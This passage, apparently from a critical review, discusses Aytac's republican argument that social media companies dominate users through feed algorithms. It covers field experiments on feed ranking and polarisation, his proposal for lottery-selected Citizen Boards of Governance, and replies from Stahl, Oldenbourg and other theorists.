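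Researchers have had more success in changing people's feelings when they targeted hostile posts directly. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users for a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024. The first three days were a baseline. For the remaining week, a browser extension used a language model to find political posts that expressed several attitudes such as partisan animosity or support for undemocratic practices. It moved these posts down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

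People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each difference to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation, though they measured these differences only a day after the experiment ended. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that they had not removed anything. Most participants had not noticed any effect on their experience of X.

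Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months from September 2024. On average, the five feed rankings they tested narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The effect on a broader index of polarisation was only 0.027 standard deviations, and just two of the five rankings had a statistically significant effect on their own. But the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

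The evidence is also mixed on Aytac's assumption that companies profit from hostility. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, found that posts selected by Twitter's engagement ranking gave people a worse view of their political opponents than posts in a chronological feed did. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, the new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. X may therefore have been promoting posts that were bad for debate without gaining any attention by doing so.

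### Does the argument need a rise in polarisation?

Nearly all of these results are about how feeds affect readers, whereas Aytac's argument is about how people decide to speak. Someone can dislike the other party as much as ever and still find it easier, or harder, to reason with its supporters. The experiments also barely changed speakers' incentives. If researchers change a few thousand feeds, a politician who gets attention by insulting people still gets it from everybody else. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about the Facebook and Instagram experiment, and Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect, because journalists and politicians would adapt to it.

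The failure to find a rise in polarisation therefore does little to weaken Aytac's argument. He needs to show that companies can substantially change how hard it is to argue in one way rather than another, and the same experiments help him do so. Piccardi and colleagues used only a browser extension to cut the number of hostile posts that people saw by 91%, so people who posted in that style lost about nine-tenths of their audience among those users. X could do the same to everyone at once, and to careful posts just as easily. These studies didn't measure how much extra effort careful speakers would then need, but it is hard to believe that they could lose most of their audience and need none.

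If this reading is right, Aytac shouldn't have conceded that domination might be confined to people in echo chambers. Pettit views domination as a capacity, so the company also dominates a citizen with a varied and civil feed, because it could change her feed tomorrow. Aytac could have said that the algorithm *interferes* with some users while the company dominates everyone who depends on it for an audience.

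Aytac might defend the concession by pointing out that the company has this power over people only if its ranking can affect them. Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that people differ in this way, since the shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved. But that is a difference in how easily the feed persuades readers. A Democrat whose opinions never change still needs X to show her posts to somebody. The people over whom the company has no power would be those who don't need its audience, and they are not the same people as those outside echo chambers.

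## What remedies follow, and how have other theorists responded?

The 2022 article is mainly a diagnosis. Aytac lists some possible remedies: a larger role for social movements, user control over algorithms, non-profit platforms, and breaking up monopolies. He also mentions direct action by platforms' workers and users, an idea he takes from the political theorist James Muldoon. He leaves the details to later work.

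Aytac distinguishes between power over content moderation and power over feeds. He suggests that moderation needs collective control, because people disagree about the rules and a platform needs some rules in common. Two people can use the same platform with different feed algorithms, however, so companies could offer a market in algorithms and let each user pick. When Aytac wrote, users could usually choose only between the newest posts and the most popular ones. A real market would take power away from the companies, but he worries that it would also fragment the public sphere. Citizens need some common awareness of public affairs before they can act together against a threat to their freedom, and they may lose that awareness if everyone sees something different. He therefore prefers collective control that leaves room for disagreement.

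Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, has since built something close to such a market, where users can choose feeds that other people have made. The idea is therefore technically feasible, though Bluesky still picks the default feed for new users. Because readers choose the feeds, someone who wants to write carefully about euthanasia would still depend on which ones her readers preferred, but no single company would decide how hard it was to reach them.

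Larger companies have little reason to follow. *Flood the Zone with Shit* (2025), a republican critique of feed algorithms, describes a 2014 experiment in which Facebook let people turn its algorithm off. They spent less time on the site and posted less. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but one alternative gives users little of the choice that a market would.

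### Citizen Boards of Governance

Aytac settled on a remedy, Citizen Boards of Governance, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* (*Journal of Politics*, 2024). These boards would be groups of randomly selected citizens inside the largest social media and search companies, with binding power over their algorithms. Other writers had already suggested similar councils, but in less detail.

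Each company would have a board of 51 people serving three-year terms. A third would leave every year, so that experienced members could teach new ones and members would not have to rely too heavily on experts. The lottery would be stratified so that the board resembled the population in important respects and included enough of the platform's users. Service would be voluntary but well paid, to stop the wealthy from dominating the pool of volunteers. The country's ten largest political parties would each appoint one expert, and these ten experts would train and advise the members and supervise the lottery.

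Suppose members of Facebook's board suspect that its feed rewards abuse. While setting their agenda, they would have to hold an adversarial hearing, in which rival experts attack each other's claims. Campaign groups that had collected enough signatures could send a representative, and the board would have to relate its agenda to what it heard. It could then freeze the algorithm, veto a planned replacement, or commission a new one. For a new one, it would describe the effects it wanted, choose a university or another team to do the work, and oblige Facebook to cooperate. Facebook and the public would share the cost.

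The board would also have to explain in public how the algorithm affected democratic debate. Facebook could dispute that explanation in an administrative court, and constitutional courts could hear complaints about discrimination or free speech. But no court could overrule the board merely because the judges thought its decision was bad for democracy.

Aytac doesn't promise that the boards would choose good algorithms, but he expects people to choose differently as citizens than as consumers. A smoker who wants a cigarette may still support a smoking ban, and someone who can't stop scrolling might similarly vote for a less personalised feed. Neither companies nor governments are likely to introduce algorithms that draw attention to political corruption, but he thinks citizens would have an interest in them.

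Aytac admits that 51 people are too few to represent a population accurately, but says that the boards of the five major companies would together do better. In a simple lottery, a group making up 2% of the population would have about a 36% chance of having no member on a particular board, and less than a 1% chance of having none on any of the five. Stratifying the lottery would help, but only for the groups that the organisers thought to count. And since each board governs only its own company, a group with a member on Google's board could still have none on the board that governs Facebook.

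### Why not break up the companies, or let the state decide?

Aytac has two objections to breaking up platforms. A platform is valuable for public debate partly because so many people use it, so splitting its network would destroy some of that value. The resulting companies would also still have their own algorithms, and citizens still couldn't use those algorithms to bring neglected issues to public attention. He sees a dilemma, because a shared public sphere seems to require the concentrated power he objects to. He proposes keeping that power concentrated but preventing any lasting group from holding it.

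Politicians are one such group. They want to be re-elected and face heavy lobbying, and if they controlled the feeds, they could protect themselves from the criticism that is supposed to restrain them. Aytac compares this to a defendant choosing the jury. He doubts that elected platform boards would be much better, since elections favour people with money and organisation. People chosen by lottery have no campaign to fund and cannot run for another term.

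This is a good argument for a lottery, but Aytac's design still gives politicians influence, because parties appoint the experts who supervise it. Ten rival parties might watch each other closely enough to prevent cheating. In a country like the United States, however, the ten largest parties include several that hardly anyone votes for, and each would have as much say as the governing party. Aytac also complains that the Oversight Board exists only as long as the company wants it, but his own boards would depend on the legislature in the same way, since the legislature that created them could abolish them. Constitutional protection might solve this, but he doesn't propose it.

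He also says little about how national boards would govern multinational companies. Most of the platforms he discusses are American, so a Dutch law could not easily put citizens inside Meta's headquarters. The Netherlands could make a board a condition of doing business there, but it would have to accept that Meta might leave. It might also face opposition from the US government, which has already sided with X against a much milder EU penalty.

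### Could 51 citizens do the job?

Most board members would be unable to read the code they governed, but Aytac replies that they could judge it by its results, for example by checking whether an algorithm makes mistakes equally often about different ethnic groups. Some algorithms are so complex that nobody can explain their decisions, but this is as much a problem for company directors as for citizens. A board could also choose an algorithm people understand over one that works better.

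Effects on public debate are hard to measure, which makes judging by results difficult. In 2020, researchers tested a chronological feed on Facebook. It was more civil than the algorithmic feed but contained more content from untrustworthy sources, and the results took three years to appear. A board that had to choose between those two feeds would need similar studies and would still face a hard choice. But it would be well placed to get them done, because it could require the company to cooperate.

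The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects to giving randomly selected bodies the power to make policy, because voters can't remove their members. Aytac answers that his boards would take power from companies, which are even less accountable, and would leave the powers of elected bodies unchanged. He is right, but he compares the boards only with the companies. Voters could instead ask parliament to regulate algorithms more closely, and Lafont's objection still counts against choosing a board over that.

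A board might also fail to give control to the citizens who are not on it. Someone whose posts become less visible under the board's new algorithm did not choose its 51 members, just as she did not choose Facebook's executives. But the members are much like her other fellow citizens, will soon be ordinary users again, and must give reasons that she can challenge. She might therefore reasonably put her loss down to tough luck, as Pettit hopes someone with a new prison near their home could. She could less easily do so if Facebook had made the decision.

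### Who should have a vote?

In a note to the 2022 article, Aytac suggested that the electorate should be a platform's users in a given political community. This would avoid needing a theory of how to represent non-users, who could sign up if they wanted a say. By 2024 he had changed his mind. He now says that users may need separate bodies to protect their data, but that those bodies shouldn't control algorithms, because all citizens have comparable interests in the quality of the public sphere.

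The change reflects a broader shift in the argument. The 2022 article is about companies' power over people's choices, while the 2024 paper starts from the principle that no elite should control how the public forms its opinions. Aytac thinks democrats of several schools can accept this principle, whether or not they share Pettit's view of freedom. On this principle, Facebook's power matters even to someone who has never used it, because she may, for example, read a newspaper that depends on Facebook for its audience. Aytac cites figures showing that Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of news websites' external traffic in 2017. In 2016, Facebook had begun to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers, which made news outlets much less visible.

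The later answer is better because the earlier one would have required people who objected to Facebook's power to become users before they could vote against it. But the later answer is harder to derive from domination alone, since the company can silence mainly its users. Non-users have a claim to a vote because they too lose some control over the government if other citizens can't challenge it effectively.

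The 2024 paper is also narrower in that its boards deal mainly with ranking and recommendation, whereas in 2022 Aytac thought moderation was the more obvious candidate for collective control. He limits the boards because he thinks a group of non-specialists can master only one subject. They might still discuss the automated moderation of hate speech, and he hopes that boards for other subjects would follow. Until then, a company could follow all its board's orders about ranking and still suspend an account like that of Lawyers for Civil Rights.

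### Does the focus on users miss the public?

Titus Stahl, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, criticises neo-republicans such as Aytac in an undated conference abstract, *Taking the Public Sphere Seriously*. He objects that they treat domination as happening first to individual users and only secondarily to the public sphere. Stahl starts instead from Habermas's idea that a democratic public can reflect on itself. If private companies control the main means of communication, they can obstruct that reflection, and Stahl thinks they then dominate the whole public, including people who stay off social media. He argues that user-owned cooperatives would not solve this, because they would put only part of the public in charge. He wants institutions modelled on European public broadcasters, which would be independent of the state, subject to constitutional requirements, and open to challenge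 by citizens.

Aytac can reply that he already counts effects on the political system as part of what makes domination quasi-public. The objection is strong against his 2022 note about the user base, but much weaker against the 2024 boards, which draw their members from all citizens for roughly the reason Stahl gives.

The remaining disagreement is practical. Creating a new public platform would avoid a fight with shareholders, but the platform would start without an audience, and network effects would make it hard to attract one. Aytac's boards would govern the platforms that people already use. The two ideas are compatible, because a public platform would need governors whom politicians didn't control, and a lottery is one way to choose them.

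### Can break-ups and user votes work together?

In *Grenzen digitaler Demoi* (roughly, "The Boundaries of Digital Peoples"), Andreas Oldenbourg (2024) starts from premises similar to Aytac's but concludes that Meta should be broken up. Oldenbourg, whom Aytac thanks for comments on the 2022 article, argues that one company has too much power over people's options. He cites the article to support his case, taking from it the point that these options include taking part in public debate as well as consuming things.

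Oldenbourg would split Meta by platform, so that Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp had different owners. This largely avoids Aytac's first objection to break-ups, because each platform would keep its whole network. People who left Facebook for Instagram would also no longer be subject to the same company. Aytac's second objection still applies, since each new company would control its own algorithm.

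Oldenbourg accepts that break-ups are not enough and adds two kinds of control. He thinks the state should make the rules that have to be the same for everyone, such as those on hate speech, and users' representatives should help run the companies alongside employees and shareholders. His model is the German system that gives employees a say in their firms, but he wants a stronger version because that system gives shareholders the last word. Users who live under dictatorships could also take part.

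Aytac gives users this role because he thinks the right to control a power belongs to those subject to it, and that being affected by it is not enough. He also thinks the state should stay out of some questions. One person may enjoy seeking attention online, while another wants to read quietly and comment only on what she knows well. A law against feeds that reward attention-seeking would impose one idea of a good life on both.

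This challenge also applies to Aytac's boards, and his comparison with smoking bans strengthens it by suggesting that citizens might use the boards to protect people from their own bad habits. His best reply is that no feed is neutral, because every feed favours somebody, and that a board has to justify its decisions by their effects on democratic debate. But he would then have to give up some of his own examples, such as a board making feeds less personal to tackle addiction, because under his rules tackling addiction wouldn't be enough of a reason by itself.

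Oldenbourg suggests that interest groups could represent users with different views of how a feed should work, but Aytac would expect the groups with the most money to do best. Choosing some of the representatives by lot would reduce that risk.

### Are the companies the whole problem?

Like Pettit, Aytac looks for an agent who dominates. Radical republicans can agree that Facebook is such an agent and still find the account incomplete, because Aytac says too little about the structures that made Facebook powerful. If Facebook closed, network effects and patient investors would probably produce a successor. In *Transnational Digital Domination and Transnational Platform Democratization*, a second conference abstract, Stahl adopts Aytac's term "quasi-public domination" but argues that this power also comes from the design of algorithms and the infrastructure beneath them. He concludes that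 regulating companies after the fact will not work, and that democracies should invest in alternatives that allow collective control across borders.

The other missing element is how platforms affect people's minds. People get used to the way things are and stop thinking they could change it. Oldenbourg describes a similar process in which users build an attractive public persona on a platform until using the platform becomes part of how they live, which makes them less likely to leave. Even people who used Twitter to criticise Elon Musk's takeover of the company had to do so in a way that its algorithm would reward.

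Aytac could accept most of this without changing his theory. He already uses network effects to explain why companies have power over people, and he could use habit to explain why people put up with it. He could also argue that structures dominate people only if they put someone in a position to interfere. The boards are a structural reform, because they would change who controls an algorithm no matter who owned the company.

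The structural point weakens the remedy more than the diagnosis. Suppose a board ordered a calmer feed and people spent less time on Facebook, as they did when they turned its algorithm off in 2014. Facebook would lose advertising revenue, and some users might move to a platform too small to have a board. These losses would come from market competition, without anyone having interfered, so a theory that covers only domination by agents would have trouble explaining what had gone wrong.

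### How widely have theorists taken up the article?

Political theorists who work on platforms have cited the article, but many only briefly. Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, cites it in one sentence to support the view that companies dominate users who have little choice but to stay. Patberg mainly objects that reformers redesign social media before deciding what democracy needs from it. He argues that social media should help people outside the centre of politics to influence decisions there. Aytac gives social media a similar role in contestation.

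Other republicans have reached similar conclusions through different arguments. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination: A Case for Republican Liberty in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that social media algorithms dominate people individually and politically, but does not mention Aytac in a survey of earlier republican work on AI. *Flood the Zone with Shit* takes the phrase "digital domination" from the legal scholar Tamar Megiddo, who used it in 2020 mainly to describe what governments do to citizens. Nobody appears to have published a reply devoted to Aytac's article.
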